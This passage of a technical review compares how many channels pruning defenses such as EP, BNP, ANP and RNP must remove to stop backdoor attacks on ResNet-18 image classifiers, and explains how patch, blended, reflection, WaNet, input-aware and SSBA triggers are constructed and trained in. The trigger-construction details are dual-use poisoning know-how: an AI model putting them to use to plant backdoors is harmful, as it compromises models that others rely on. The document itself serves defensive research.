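
Zheng and colleagues also trained networks at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%, but for these they report attack success at the default *u* = 3 instead of counts. Each cell below lists the attack success rate, in percent, before pruning, after EP and after BNP.

| Attack | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, all-to-one | 99.94 → 0.91 / 2.16 | 99.99 → 0.83 / 0.67 | 100.00 → 0.86 / 1.60 |
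| Patch, all-to-all | 88.57 → 0.73 / 7.99 | 92.78 → 0.70 / 5.64 | 93.89 → 0.61 / 0.72 |
| Blended | 99.62 → 2.29 / 2.44 | 81.33 → 5.49 / 9.21 | 99.63 → 2.24 / 2.71 |
| Label-consistent | 4.73 → 0.65 / 0.84 | 92.23 → 15.91 / 12.06 | 98.83 → 0.91 / 7.03 |
| Reflection | 99.59 → 24.08 / 21.22 | 97.98 → 4.51 / 2.08 | 98.40 → 8.90 / 6.48 |
| Input-aware | 64.00 → 5.21 / 4.19 | 65.50 → 1.83 / 2.14 | 97.91 → 0.94 / 0.64 |
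| WaNet | 46.82 → 14.17 / 1.24 | 94.55 → 10.13 / 1.78 | 99.67 → 2.80 / 3.39 |

At a poisoning rate of 10%, both methods reduced every attack's success rate to below 10%. At lower poisoning rates, both methods missed that threshold against the label-consistent attack at 5% and the reflection attack at 1%, and EP also missed it against WaNet at 1% and 5%. The label-consistent attack didn't work at 1%. These failures are consistent with the weaker signal that both methods get at low poisoning rates. The methods would have to loosen their cut-offs in these cases to bring the success rate down to 10%, so the counts in the eight-attack table apply only to a poisoning rate of 10%.

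The patch is the exception. Even at 1%, EP cut its success to 0.91% while lowering accuracy by 0.21 points. BNP cut success to 2.16% but lowered accuracy from 95.03% to 92.22%.

The table also suggests that results vary between runs. Before pruning, the blended attack succeeded 99.62% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, 81.33% at 5% and 99.63% at 10%. More poisoned images should make an attack stronger, so the dip at 5% is more likely due to chance differences in training than to the rate itself.

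ANP was much more sensitive to the poisoning rate in the 2023 experiments by Li, Lyu and colleagues. Against an all-to-one patch at 10%, it left 0.53% attack success and 91.61% clean accuracy. At 1%, it left 75.8% attack success and 59.42% clean accuracy. EP and BNP removed a patch backdoor at 1% with little loss of accuracy, so a low rate seems to make the right channels harder for ANP to find rather than spread the backdoor over many channels. However, the two groups trained their own networks, so their results may not be directly comparable.

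The number of channels ANP removes can also rise with the rate. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large benchmark, reports that ANP removed 328 channels at 5% and 466 at 10% against SIG, a clean-label attack that adds a wave pattern.

### Later counts

Li, Lyu and colleagues published a larger table of counts in 2023, covering 12 attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. It compares ANP with their own method, reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP). RNP starts by training the network to make mistakes on 500 clean images until its accuracy is no better than guessing. It then freezes the damaged weights and learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for each filter to recover accuracy on the same images. Filters with low mask values are considered likely to carry the backdoor, and RNP removes them from the original network.

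These counts measure something different from the 2022 counts. RNP pruning continued until clean accuracy had dropped by about two points, and ANP was tuned for its best overall result. Neither procedure is designed to find the smallest number of channels that must be pruned to stop the attack. The table below compares the five shared all-to-one attacks, with the remaining attack success in brackets. The last column adds 2025 results from Iwahana and colleagues, who used the same architecture, dataset and poisoning rate but report only attack success.

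| Attack | ANP, Zheng and colleagues | ANP, Li, Lyu and colleagues | RNP, Li, Lyu and colleagues | ANP, Iwahana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 4 (5.23%) | 94 (0.53%) | 41 (0.20%) | 2.67% |
| Blended | 27 (5.21%) | 42 (0.50%) | 28 (0.33%) | 91.12% |
| Label-consistent | 256 (7.20%) | 135 (15.20%) | 103 (8.87%) | not tested |
| Input-aware | 36 (4.83%) | 69 (9.20%) | 59 (15.24%) | 0.83% |
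| WaNet | 3 (1.31%) | 126 (13.14%) | 92 (10.98%) | 1.48% |

The results again differ most for WaNet. ANP stopped it by removing three channels in 2022, but in 2023 attack success was still above 10% after ANP had removed 126. The stopping rule can't explain this, because a network that needs only three removals should have been safe long before 126. The networks must have differed, or ANP must have ranked their channels very differently.

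ANP's results against the blended attack vary widely between studies. It stopped the attack by removing 27 channels in one study and 42 in the other, but barely weakened it in the 2025 tests. RNP did no better in those tests, leaving the blended attack at 89.07% and WaNet at 87.78%, compared with 0.33% and 10.98% in its own paper. Iwahana and colleagues attribute such failures to existing methods' low precision in identifying backdoor channels.

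Li, Lyu and colleagues conclude from their counts that complex attacks create more backdoor channels, citing the label-consistent attack and WaNet among their examples. The trigger has a consistent effect within their table, where the rank correlation between ANP's counts and RNP's across the 12 attacks is 0.89. But both methods learn a mask from the same kind of clean data, so they may make the same mistakes. The 2022 counts support the conclusion for the label-consistent attack, whose lowest count is higher than any other attack's lowest count there too. They contradict it for WaNet, unless the count of three is a fluke of one training run.

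In the 2023 paper, attack success with the patch was still 81% after RNP had removed 23 channels, and 0.2% after 41. Under the rule of stopping below 10%, RNP's count would be between 24 and 41, compared with two for EP on another network with the same type of trigger.

Removing either of two non-overlapping sets of channels stops the patch attack with almost no loss of clean accuracy. In a further experiment, Li, Lyu and colleagues restricted RNP to one of the network's four stages at a time. Removing 62 channels from the third stage cut attack success to 9.01%, with clean accuracy at 93.10%. Removing 55 from the fourth stage cut it to 6.50%, with clean accuracy at 93.61%. The trigger's signal has to pass through both stages, so a defender can block it in either.

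Other papers give the number of channels only as an overall percentage. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) estimates each neuron's average contribution to the attack across many combinations of removed neurons. It reports removing a backdoor by pruning 1% of the neurons, compared with about 25% for fine-pruning. *Contrastive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2025) also reports about 1%. Its method reconstructs a trigger, adds it to clean images, trains the network to separate the clean and triggered images more sharply, and prunes the channels that respond most differently to them.

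In a ResNet-18, 1% would be 48 channels, more than twice the highest of the lowest counts in the eight-attack table, so the newer percentage does not replace the older counts. A single rounded figure for all attacks also can't show whether one trigger needs more channels than another.

*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) trained a much larger set of networks, with 200 backdoored ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of three triggers: a white patch, the same patch blended in at 20% strength, and WaNet. The poisoning rate varied from 5% to 50%, and each backdoored network had a clean twin with the same random seed and training settings. The aim was to detect backdoors with a metanetwork, a network that takes another network's weights as its input.

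The results by trigger are detection scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A metanetwork that worked only at the level of individual channels and weights scored 0.977 on the patch, 0.454 on the blended patch and 0.553 on WaNet. A much simpler detector that used only summary statistics for each layer scored 0.986, 0.999 and 0.997. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suggest that the simpler detector did better because it is less prone to overfitting when training examples are scarce. The metanetwork's low scores on the blended patch and WaNet therefore probably reflect its own limits. They don't show that these backdoors are spread over more channels than the patch backdoor, and they don't measure how many channels each one uses.

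The same networks could provide that estimate. BNP needs only clean images, so it could be run on all 600 networks. This would give 200 pruning counts per trigger, enough to compare differences between triggers with differences between training runs.

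## Fixed triggers: patches and blended images

Patches and blended pictures are both fixed triggers, because the attacker adds the same pattern to every image. A 3 × 3 patch in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image changes nine of its 1,024 pixels, while a blended picture changes nearly all of them. Despite this difference, most of the counts on ResNet-18 don't show that blended pictures need more channels than patches.

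### How each trigger changes a pixel

A patch overwrites the pixels it covers. Gu and colleagues put their patch in the bottom right corner of handwritten digits because that corner is dark in every clean image, so an ordinary digit could not set off the backdoor by accident. The corner of a photograph can contain anything, so for CIFAR-10 Wu and Wang used a 3 × 3 checkerboard, which few photographs would contain in that spot.

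The blended attack comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They attacked face-recognition systems by mixing a second picture, either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, into the photographs. If *x* is a pixel of the photograph, *t* is the trigger pixel at the same position and α is the blend ratio, the new pixel is

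αt + (1 − α)x

Wu and Wang used α = 0.2 on CIFAR-10. With brightness measured from 0 to 255, if the photograph's pixel is 100 and the trigger's is 250, the result is 0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 100 = 130. A patch would have set the pixel to 250. The size of the change depends on the photograph, since a pixel that started at 200 would rise by only 10, to 210. But the formula always dims the photograph by a fifth and adds the same faint picture, αt.

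Chen and colleagues also pasted glasses onto faces, replacing only the pixels that the glasses covered. Their general formula blends the trigger into a chosen area at a chosen opacity. A small area at full opacity gives a patch, and the whole image at low opacity gives a blended trigger. The two attacks are therefore extremes of the same method, and a researcher could vary area and opacity separately.

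The trigger's opacity can also differ between training and test time. Chen and colleagues trained a network on faces with glasses at 20% opacity, then attacked it with fully opaque ones. With 57 poisoned photographs added to a training set of about 600,000, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. In their blending experiments, too, a more opaque trigger at test time worked better. Both results fit a detector whose response grows with the strength of the pattern. If so, the number of channels that must be pruned to stop a faint trigger may be too low for a stronger one, because weak channels left in the network could contribute enough to make the attack succeed.

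### Reflections

A reflection trigger imitates a photograph taken through glass. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, add a second photograph to the original without dimming the original:

x + (r ⊗ k)

Here *r* is the reflected photograph, ⊗ is convolution and *k* is a small grid of weights that determines the kind of reflection. A single weight between 0.05 and 0.4 fades the reflected photograph, as when the object and its reflection are both in focus. A bell-shaped grid blurs it, as when the reflection is out of focus. A grid with two separated weights produces a double image, as when light bounces off both surfaces of thick glass. With a single weight of 0.2, the pixel in the earlier example would become 100 + 50 = 150, compared with 130 for the blend.

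The original reflection attack resembles blending, but it uses many reflections instead of one fixed pattern. Liu and colleagues repeatedly trained networks with candidate reflections from a public collection of photographs and kept the 200 that most often made networks assign other images to the target class. They added one of these at random to each poisoned image, in one of the three styles. The network therefore has to recognize many pictures, or something they have in common, such as blurred or doubled edges. The attack was also clean-label, because they poisoned only images that already belonged to the target class.

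This variety may explain why the reflection attack's lowest count in the eight-attack table is six, compared with two for the blended attack. Zheng and colleagues found that BNP needed more clean images against reflections than against other attacks. They suggest that a channel's responses to clean and triggered images are closer together for reflections. That would make backdoor channels harder to pick out, so some of the six removals may have been unnecessary.

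### Whether a larger trigger needs more channels

EP and BNP stopped both the all-to-one patch attack and the blended attack by removing two or three channels. The blended trigger covers a hundred times as many pixels as the patch, but stopping it did not require removing more channels.

This makes sense if a channel can add up weak evidence from the whole image. Suppose the average squared difference between trigger pixels and image pixels is *D* in both attacks. A 3 × 3 patch then makes a total squared change of 9*D*. A blend with α = 0.2 changes each pixel by a fifth as much, so the squared change is 0.04*D* per pixel and 1,024 × 0.04*D* ≈ 41*D* over the image, about 4.6 times the patch's total. Because the blended pattern is the same in every triggered image, and channels in late layers receive information from most or all of the image, a single channel could collect this signal.

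In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) constructed backdoors by overwriting a path through a trained network. They found that a path one channel wide was usually enough to detect a patch.

Blended triggers that networks learn in training also seem to produce channels that stand out. Zheng and colleagues report that CLP worked well against the blended attack with any cut-off from three to five standard deviations above the layer's mean. In a layer of 512 channels, at most 19 can lie at least five standard deviations above the mean. The range of cut-offs that worked well was much narrower for the clean-label attack they tested.

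The two attacks may differ in how much they depend on a single channel. Zheng and colleagues plotted the effect of removing single channels from the same layer, in the last stage of ResNet-18, and the sensitivity scale extends further for the patch than for the blend. But the blend's scale still reaches 6, and a fall of 6 in the loss multiplies the probability of the true label by about 400 on a typical image, so one channel can matter a great deal to either attack.

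ANP's channel counts were higher for the blend in the 2022 table but higher for the patch in the 2023 results from Li, Lyu and colleagues. Trigger area has no consistent effect in these figures, but the figures come from different networks, and none of the experiments varied area alone.

A direct test would enlarge one random-noise pattern from 3 × 3 pixels to the full 32 × 32 while lowering its opacity from 100% to about 9%, which keeps the total squared change at 9*D*. At each size, the researcher would find the fewest channels that must be removed to stop the attack, using several networks to show how much this count varies between training runs. If the count stayed the same at every size, area would not affect it.

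The test would also need a control with the same area and opacity but new noise in every image. If the count rose only in the control, the low counts would be explained by the pattern staying the same across images. The 2026 networks from Kalogeropoulos and colleagues could already be used to test opacity, since one set has a solid white patch and another has the same patch at 20% strength.

### Why ANP removes hundreds of channels

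The largest numbers reported for blended triggers come from ANP. Wu and Wang tested eight combinations of perturbation limit and number of steps against a blended backdoor in ResNet-18, using 500 clean images.

| Perturbation limit | Steps | Channels removed | Attack success after pruning | Clean accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 159 | 65.19% | 93.62% |
| 10% | 2 | 188 | 13.40% | 93.07% |
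| 10% | 5 | 235 | 1.06% | 92.95% |
| 10% | 10 | 259 | 0.90% | 92.72% |
| 40% | 1 | 233 | 0.46% | 93.44% |
| 40% | 2 | 239 | 1.30% | 94.07% |
| 40% | 5 | 281 | 5.30% | 93.57% |
| 40% | 10 | 296 | 31.34% | 94.28% |

ANP removed between 3.3% and 6.2% of the network's channels, while EP and BNP stopped a blended attack on the same architecture by removing two channels. Part of the difference comes from the stopping rule, because ANP prunes to a fixed mask threshold even if the attack has already failed. When Zheng and colleagues stopped ANP as soon as attack success fell below 10%, it had removed 27 channels. The networks were different, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole gap between 27 and 233.

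ANP also flags channels that the backdoor doesn't need. Extra steps removed more channels with a perturbation limit of either 10% or 40%, but they weakened the attack only at 10%. At 40%, more of the attack survived. Wu and Wang explain that a small one-step perturbation is too weak to expose all the backdoor channels, while a large perturbation refined over many steps makes ordinary channels look suspicious. The run that removed 296 channels therefore probably missed some important ones that the 233-channel run had removed.

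Most of those 296 channels can't have contributed much to classifying clean images either, since pruning them only reduced clean accuracy from 94.82% to 94.28%. When ANP removes many channels with little loss of accuracy, many of those channels may have contributed little to either task.

### Whether blended triggers use channels that clean images activate

Another experiment appears to show that the channels carrying a blended trigger are hard to tell apart from ordinary ones. Wu and Wang compared four defenses on six backdoored ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks were a patch, a blend of random noise, an input-aware trigger under both labelling rules, and two clean-label attacks. Each defense received 500 clean images (1% of the training set), and the results are averaged over five runs with different random seeds. Wu and Wang report no spread for the undefended networks,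 so the five runs may have repeated only the defense, using the same network each time.

Before any defense, the patch succeeded 99.97% of the time and the blend 100%. FP reduced the patch's success rate to 5.34%, but the blend's only to 65.39%. This may be because the blended backdoor uses channels that clean images also activate, which FP would keep.

But FP also retrains the network after pruning. Wu and Wang also tested fine-tuning, which is retraining without pruning, and repeated the comparison with 50 and 5,000 clean images. The table gives the remaining attack success in percent. The fine-tuning results are for the lower of the two learning rates they tried.

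| Clean images | FP, patch | FP, blend | Fine-tuning, patch | Fine-tuning, blend | ANP, patch | ANP, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.71 | 99.95 | 82.58 | 100.00 | 0.45 | 5.70 |
| 500 | 5.34 | 65.39 | 11.70 | 47.17 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 5,000 | 1.83 | 0.38 | 2.60 | 0.86 | 3.34 | 2.13 |

Fine-tuning shows the same gap between the triggers at 500 images, although it doesn't rank or remove channels. With 5,000 images the gap reverses, and FP works slightly better against the blend than against the patch. The larger set probably changed the retraining more than the ranking, since 500 images should be enough to estimate a channel's average activation fairly well. After FP, the clean accuracy of the blended network was 92.40% with 500 images and 88.26% with 5,000, so the larger set seems to have altered the weights much more.

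The 65.39% figure therefore shows that a blended backdoor can survive light retraining better than a patch, but not which channels carry the backdoor. Measuring attack success after FP's pruning step, before any retraining, would be more informative.

Other results make the gap look even less dependable. In the Lipschitzness paper, Zheng and colleagues report that FP cut the blended attack's success on CIFAR-10 to 3.24%, with clean accuracy at 90.92%. In the paper that introduced EP and BNP, Zheng and colleagues give attack success as 90.92% and clean accuracy as 70.92%. Both papers list the same accuracy and attack success for the undefended network, to two decimal places, and 90.92 is the clean accuracy in one and the attack success in the other. One of the tables probably contains a copying error.

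In both papers, FP performed about equally poorly against the patch and the blend on Tiny-ImageNet. It left attack success rates of 57.42% for the patch and 62.17% for the blend in the Lipschitzness paper, and 99.48% and 99.76% in the other.

Training settings can also determine whether clean images activate the backdoor channels. In the original *Fine-Pruning* experiments, pruning reduced the success of a face-recognition backdoor from 99% to 0%. The trigger was a pair of sunglasses, which covers pixels as a patch does. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) trained a network with the same kind of trigger but changed settings such as the learning rate and batch size. Clean faces then activated the backdoor neurons too. After FP, attack success was still 95.97% for the sunglasses and 99.69% for a Post-it note on traffic signs, so opaque triggers can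 defeat FP as blended ones can.

The network may not need the channels behind a blended trigger, even if clean images activate them. In the eight-attack comparison, removing two channels stopped the blended attack without lowering clean accuracy. Those channels may have responded to clean images but only duplicated what other channels provide. Researchers could check this by recording how active the two channels were on clean images.

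### Why all-to-all labels raise the count

Changing only the labelling rule has a clearer effect. With the same kind of patch, switching from all-to-one to all-to-all more than tripled the counts, to seven from EP and ten from BNP.

Under all-to-all labels, the network must combine the patch with what is in the picture. Under all-to-one labels, a channel that detects the patch can simply add a large amount to the target class's score, whatever the picture contains. Adding a fixed amount to each class's score cannot work for all-to-all labels. To turn an airplane into an automobile, the patch must add more to the automobile score than to the airplane score. To turn an automobile into a bird, it must add more to bird than to automobile. The required amount keeps rising through all ten classes to truck. But a truck must become an airplane, so the patch would also have to add more to airplane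 than to truck, which is impossible because truck already gains more than airplane.

Adding more patch detectors to the last layer doesn't help if they all respond the same way to every picture. Some channels must respond differently to the patch on an airplane and the patch on a truck.

Gu and colleagues described one way to do this in their digit experiments. Two copies of the classifier would run side by side, one with correct labels and one with shifted labels, and a third network would detect the trigger and choose between them. The attacker can't add these extra networks, so training has to fit the same behavior into the original one. Training succeeded, with an average error of 0.56% on triggered digits, measured against the shifted labels.

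The count also doesn't have to rise under this arrangement. If a single channel signalled the patch's presence to the rest of the network, removing it would stop the attack for all ten classes. Counts of seven and ten suggest either that the networks had several channels that detected the patch or that EP and BNP found the later, combining channels first.

At least some of the channels probably carried the backdoor for several classes. If each class had depended on its own channel, removing seven would have left the attack working on three of the ten classes, for a success rate of about 28%. After EP removed seven channels, the success rate was 2.00%.

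The all-to-all rule also makes retraining less effective. Zheng and colleagues found that attack success for the all-to-one patch was 2.16% after fine-tuning and 2.97% after FP, compared with 60.76% and 66.82% for the all-to-all patch. Pruning without retraining can still work well, since CLP at its default setting cut attack success for the all-to-all patch to 1.06%.

ANP has difficulty with the all-to-all patch, but not with every all-to-all trigger. Wu and Wang used ANP on input-aware triggers and found almost no difference between the two rules, with 0.88% left under all-to-one and 0.86% under all-to-all. ANP can therefore still find the important channels in some networks that must combine trigger and class.

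### Triggers that need two objects

Attackers can also require several patterns to appear together as the trigger. Veldanda and Garg trained a CIFAR-10 network to output the target label only when a picture contained both a yellow triangle and a red square. The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time, and clean accuracy was 87.71%.

This trigger was designed to challenge Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), a defense that searches for a single neuron whose activation can send every image to the target class. ABS failed to detect the backdoor. FP barely reduced attack success, leaving it at 99.62%.

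The failure of ABS suggests that an attack may need several active neurons, but it doesn't mean that a defender must remove several. Suppose the true class leads the target class by 8 points. One channel adds 6 points to the target when it detects the triangle, and another adds 6 when it detects the square. Neither channel can change the label alone, so switching them on one at a time doesn't reveal the backdoor. Together they add 12 points, which is enough for the attack to succeed. Removing either channel leaves 6 and stops the attack, so the pruning count is one.

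The opposite design would be harder to prune. Veldanda and Garg also trained a face-recognition network in which lipstick, colored eyebrows or sunglasses could each trigger the same target label. If each accessory had its own detector, a defender would need at least three removals to disable the backdoor. After FP, the success rates were 45.04% for lipstick, 64.71% for eyebrows and 94.94% for sunglasses. Veldanda and Garg did not report how many channels carried either backdoor, so the difference between one removal and three is still a prediction.

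## Warping and sample-specific triggers

Unlike patches and blended pictures, the triggers in three well-known attacks have no constant pixel pattern that a single channel could learn to detect. WaNet bends the image, the input-aware attack generates a new pattern for each image, and SSBA hides a message in faint noise that depends on the image. The lowest counts on ResNet-18 are only three channels for WaNet, six for the input-aware attack and five for SSBA, although one might expect a network to need more channels to recognize triggers that vary this much.

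### How WaNet bends an image

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, build the trigger from a warping field. For each pixel of the new image, the field gives the position in the old image from which to take the value. The attacker creates the field in four steps:

1. Lay a *k* × *k* grid of control points over the image and draw a random horizontal and vertical shift for each point.
2. Divide the shifts by their average size, then multiply them by a strength *s*.
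3. Interpolate smoothly between the control points to get a shift for every pixel.
4. Clip any shift that would reach outside the image.

With the default settings of *k* = 4 and *s* = 0.5, 32 random numbers determine the trigger, and the control points move by an average of half a pixel in each direction. The attacker draws the warping field once and applies it to every image.

Most of the shifted positions fall between pixels, so the new value is a weighted average of the nearest ones. A position halfway between pixels of brightness 100 and 200 gets a value of 150, but if both neighbors are 100, nothing changes. The warping field is the same for every image, but it changes pixels a lot at edges and not at all in flat areas, so a plain gray image could not carry the trigger. A channel can detect a blended picture by looking for one fixed pattern, but warping adds no constant pattern for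 it to match.

Nguyen and Tran used Neural Cleanse to examine networks trained only on clean and warped images. This defense searches for the smallest patch that makes a network assign every image to a given class. It found a few scattered points, which suggested that the networks had learned pixel-level artifacts of the warp instead of the bending itself.

Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "noise mode" to the training. They applied the trigger warp to 10% of the images and gave these the target label. Another 20% got the same warp with random shifts added at every pixel, but kept their true labels. The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 94.15% of clean images and 93.55% of the noisy warps correctly, and the attack succeeded 99.55% of the time. Neural Cleanse no longer found an unusually small patch. The choice of warping field hardly mattered, since eight networks, each with a new random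 field, had an average attack success of 99.40% with a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

### How the input-aware attack ties a trigger to one image

In the input-aware attack, a second network draws the trigger. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a generator that takes an image and produces a pattern *p* for it. A companion network produces a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel *x*:

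*mp* + (1 − *m*)*x*

This is the blending formula again, except that the pattern and the mask now change with every image.

The pattern generator and the classifier train together. On average, 10% of the images get their own trigger and the target label. Another 10% get a trigger generated for a different image and keep their true label, so the classifier learns to ignore mismatched triggers. A diversity loss divides the distance between two images by the distance between their patterns, so it is large when the generator gives different images nearly the same pattern.

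The attack needs both the mismatched triggers and the diversity loss. Without the mismatched triggers, a pattern made for one image worked on almost any other. Without the diversity loss, the generator produced one pattern for all images. The classifier then had to give images with that pattern both the target label and the true label, and its accuracy never rose above 10%. With both, the attack succeeded 99.32% of the time on CIFAR-10. The classifier was right on 94.65% of clean images and on 88.16% of images carrying another image's trigger, so a trigger usually, but not always, fails on images other than its own.

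### How SSBA hides a message

WaNet and the input-aware attack require control of the training process, while SSBA only requires the attacker to alter some of the training images. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) borrowed SSBA's method from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures.

The attacker trains two networks together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and returns an image that looks almost the same. The decoder is trained to recover the string from that image. The training penalizes both decoding errors and visible changes, so the encoder learns to store the string in faint noise that depends on the image. The attacker then passes some of the training images through the encoder, always with the same string, and gives them the target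 label. The decoder is needed only to train the encoder, and the victim trains the classifier in the ordinary way.

Li, Li and colleagues tested the attack on 200 ImageNet classes with 224 × 224 pixel images and a 10% poisoning rate. A ResNet-18 gave the target label to 99.5% of triggered images. It classified 85.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 85.8% for a network trained only on clean data.

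### Why varied triggers might need more channels

Li, Li and colleagues argue that pruning works against fixed triggers because a network needs only a few independent neurons to encode a simple pattern. A sample-specific trigger is more complicated, so a few neurons may not be enough. In their test, fine-pruning (FP) removed channels from the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18. After it had removed 20% of them, or about 102 of 512, attack success had dropped sharply for a patch and a faint blended patch, but the sample-specific attack, SSBA, still succeeded more than 95% of the time.

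Nguyen and Tran make a similar argument for WaNet. They looked for a direction in the network's internal features that separates triggered images from clean ones, as can be found for older attacks, but the 5,000 clean images and 1,172 warped ones overlapped completely. They suggest that a few dominant neurons cause the separation in older attacks and that WaNet has no such neurons. They cite their Fine-Pruning experiment, in which clean accuracy was never considerably higher than attack success during pruning.

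Both arguments rely on FP, which first prunes the channels that clean images activate least. A single channel that carried the backdoor and also responded strongly to clean images would produce the same results. The experiments are evidence that the backdoor uses channels that clean images activate, but they don't show that it uses many of them.

Variety in the triggers also doesn't necessarily raise the number of channels a defender must remove. Suppose the triggers come in eight equally common kinds, and a different channel detects each kind and adds directly to the target class's score. Removing seven of these channels would leave 12.5% attack success, so a defender would have to remove all eight to get below 10%. If the eight channels instead pass their signals to one later channel, removing that channel stops the attack. The number therefore depends on where the fewest channels carry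 the signal between the trigger and the output.

### Why one shared cue might be enough

Under all-to-one labels, training favors such a narrow point because every triggered image has the same label. Huang, Li and colleagues plotted the internal features of poisoned CIFAR-10 images in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) and found that ordinary training had gathered them into a separate cluster. The plots cover only a patch attack and the label-consistent attack, so they are weak evidence about warped or sample-specific triggers.

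SSBA offers more direct evidence. Li, Li and colleagues ran 1,000 images of random noise through the encoder, and the attack succeeded on 100% of them with the ImageNet network and 99.9% with a face-recognition network. These images contain no objects, so the networks were probably responding to something the encoder adds to any input. Li, Li and colleagues give no result for random noise without the trigger, and a network may assign all such images to one class. But for this to explain both results, that class would have to be the target in both networks, one with 200 classes and the other with 100.

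When images are varied, the network seems to need noise that fits the image. When Li, Li and colleagues added the noise made for one image to another, the attack succeeded only 23.3% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 98.1% on faces. They had aligned and cropped the faces, so the encoder may have added similar noise to all of them. Even on varied images, a single late channel could still represent whether the noise fits.

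The input-aware trigger still works after heavy blurring, which suggests that the network doesn't rely on fine detail to detect it. When Nguyen and Tran smoothed the CIFAR-10 test images over 3 × 3 pixels, clean accuracy fell from 94.65% to 69.30%, but attack success was 99.61%. Their all-to-all results make it unlikely that blurring simply pushes every picture toward the target class, because in that attack the network must recognize the picture before it can shift the label. With 3 × 3 smoothing, it classified 68.37% of clean images correctly and gave the shifted label to 66.63% of triggered ones. With 5 × 5 smoothing, the rates were 34.76% and 35.29%. The network therefore seems to have detected the trigger on almost every picture it could still recognize.

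For WaNet, the shared cue could be the loss of fine detail from interpolation, which averages neighboring pixels in every warped image. In noise mode, the network would also need to distinguish the trigger from noisy warps, which are softened by interpolation too but keep their true labels. The noisy warps add a separate random shift at each pixel, so they are jagged where the trigger warp is smooth, and the network could still use a single cue that combines softness with the absence of jaggedness. Testing each of the eight WaNet networks on the other seven warping fields would help check this. If each network responded to the other fields, it would have learned to detect smooth warping in general instead of its own warp.

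### What the counts support

The low channel counts from Zheng and colleagues support the idea of a shared cue. Even the six channels for the input-aware attack are only 0.13% of the network's channels. One low count shows that removing a few channels could stop the backdoor in that network, even where another method removed many more.

These counts are slightly higher than the two channels for the patch and the blended attack, but such a small difference could be due to chance, and SSBA's count comes from a different dataset.

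The WaNet count of three channels may not apply to networks trained with noise mode. Zheng and colleagues don't mention that mode in their attack settings. If they trained without it, the three channels may have detected the pixel artifacts that Nguyen and Tran were trying to exclude. A network that must distinguish the exact warp from noisy versions of it might need more channels. This could be one reason Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) still measured 13% attack success after ANP removed 126 channels.

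Iwahana and colleagues average the trigger-activated change over many images because the same trigger tends to activate similar neurons in all of them. A sample-specific trigger might not. If ten channels each rise by 10 on a different tenth of the images, each has an average change of only 1, and none stands out. Measuring activations image by image would show whether the same few channels rise on every image, which would support one shared cue, or different channels rise on different images, which would support several detectors.

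### More recent evidence

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *BAN* that WaNet and input-aware backdoors are easier to separate from normal features than patch or blended ones. They worked on the last feature maps of ResNet-18, which contain 512 × 4 × 4 = 8,192 values. They trained a mask that gives each value a weight between 0 and 1, aiming for the weighted values to classify clean images correctly and the remainder to classify them badly. A penalty keeps the total weight low.

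| Attack | Total weight in the mask, out of 8,192 | Loss when using only the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2,259 | 0.26 |
| Blended | 2,085 | 0.20 |
| WaNet | 7,401 | 2.34 |
| Input-aware | 7,899 | 2.25 |

Xu and colleagues interpret a high loss in the last column as a sign of strong backdoor features. If they are right, the WaNet backdoor would lie in the remaining 791 units of weight, about 10% of the total, and the input-aware backdoor in 293, about 4%.

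A simpler explanation for the high losses is that the mask leaves almost nothing in the remainder. The network would then have little information to classify with, and its loss should be near ln 10, or 2.30, with or without a backdoor. That is the loss of a ten-class network that gives every class the same probability. Xu and colleagues give the same explanation for the patch attack when they learn its mask without the penalty.

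The size of the mask is also sensitive to the penalty. In an example on CIFAR-10, the mask's total weight fell from 7,898 at a penalty of 0.7 to 597 at 0.8, and the default is 0.75. Small differences between networks could therefore produce the large gap in the table. The figures can't be converted to channel counts, since 791 values could fill about 50 channels or be scattered over all 512.

Like *BAN*, *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) suggests that a subtle trigger can leave an obvious trace in the network. It examined 12 attacks designed to hide the trigger in the image or in the network's features, along with 17 defenses, and found that such attacks still introduce prominent backdoor-related neurons. This agrees with the low pruning counts, although "prominent" describes how much a neuron stands out, not how many such neurons there are.

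### Where the sensitive channels lie

The evidence on depth consists of the single-removal plots in the 2022 supplement by Zheng and colleagues, which cover one layer per attack. The WaNet plot covers the second convolutional layer in the third of ResNet-18's four stages, while the plots for the patch and blended attacks cover the second layer of the fourth stage.

This might suggest that the network detects a warp earlier than a patch, perhaps because interpolation leaves local traces that can be detected without a view of the whole image. But Zheng and colleagues describe the plotted layers only as "typical", not as the layers with the most sensitive channels, and they show no other layer for the same attack. In 2023, Li, Lyu and colleagues could stop a patch backdoor by pruning in either the third or the fourth stage, so sensitive channels in one stage don't rule out others elsewhere.

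Wu and Wang suggested the opposite after pruning a small digit classifier. They guessed that simple triggers tend to use shallow layers, so a patch would use earlier layers than a warp. Repeating the single-removal test in all 20 layers, on several networks for each attack, would settle the question. The supplement has no plots of this test for the input-aware attack or SSBA.

### Why a failed defense does not show a widely spread backdoor

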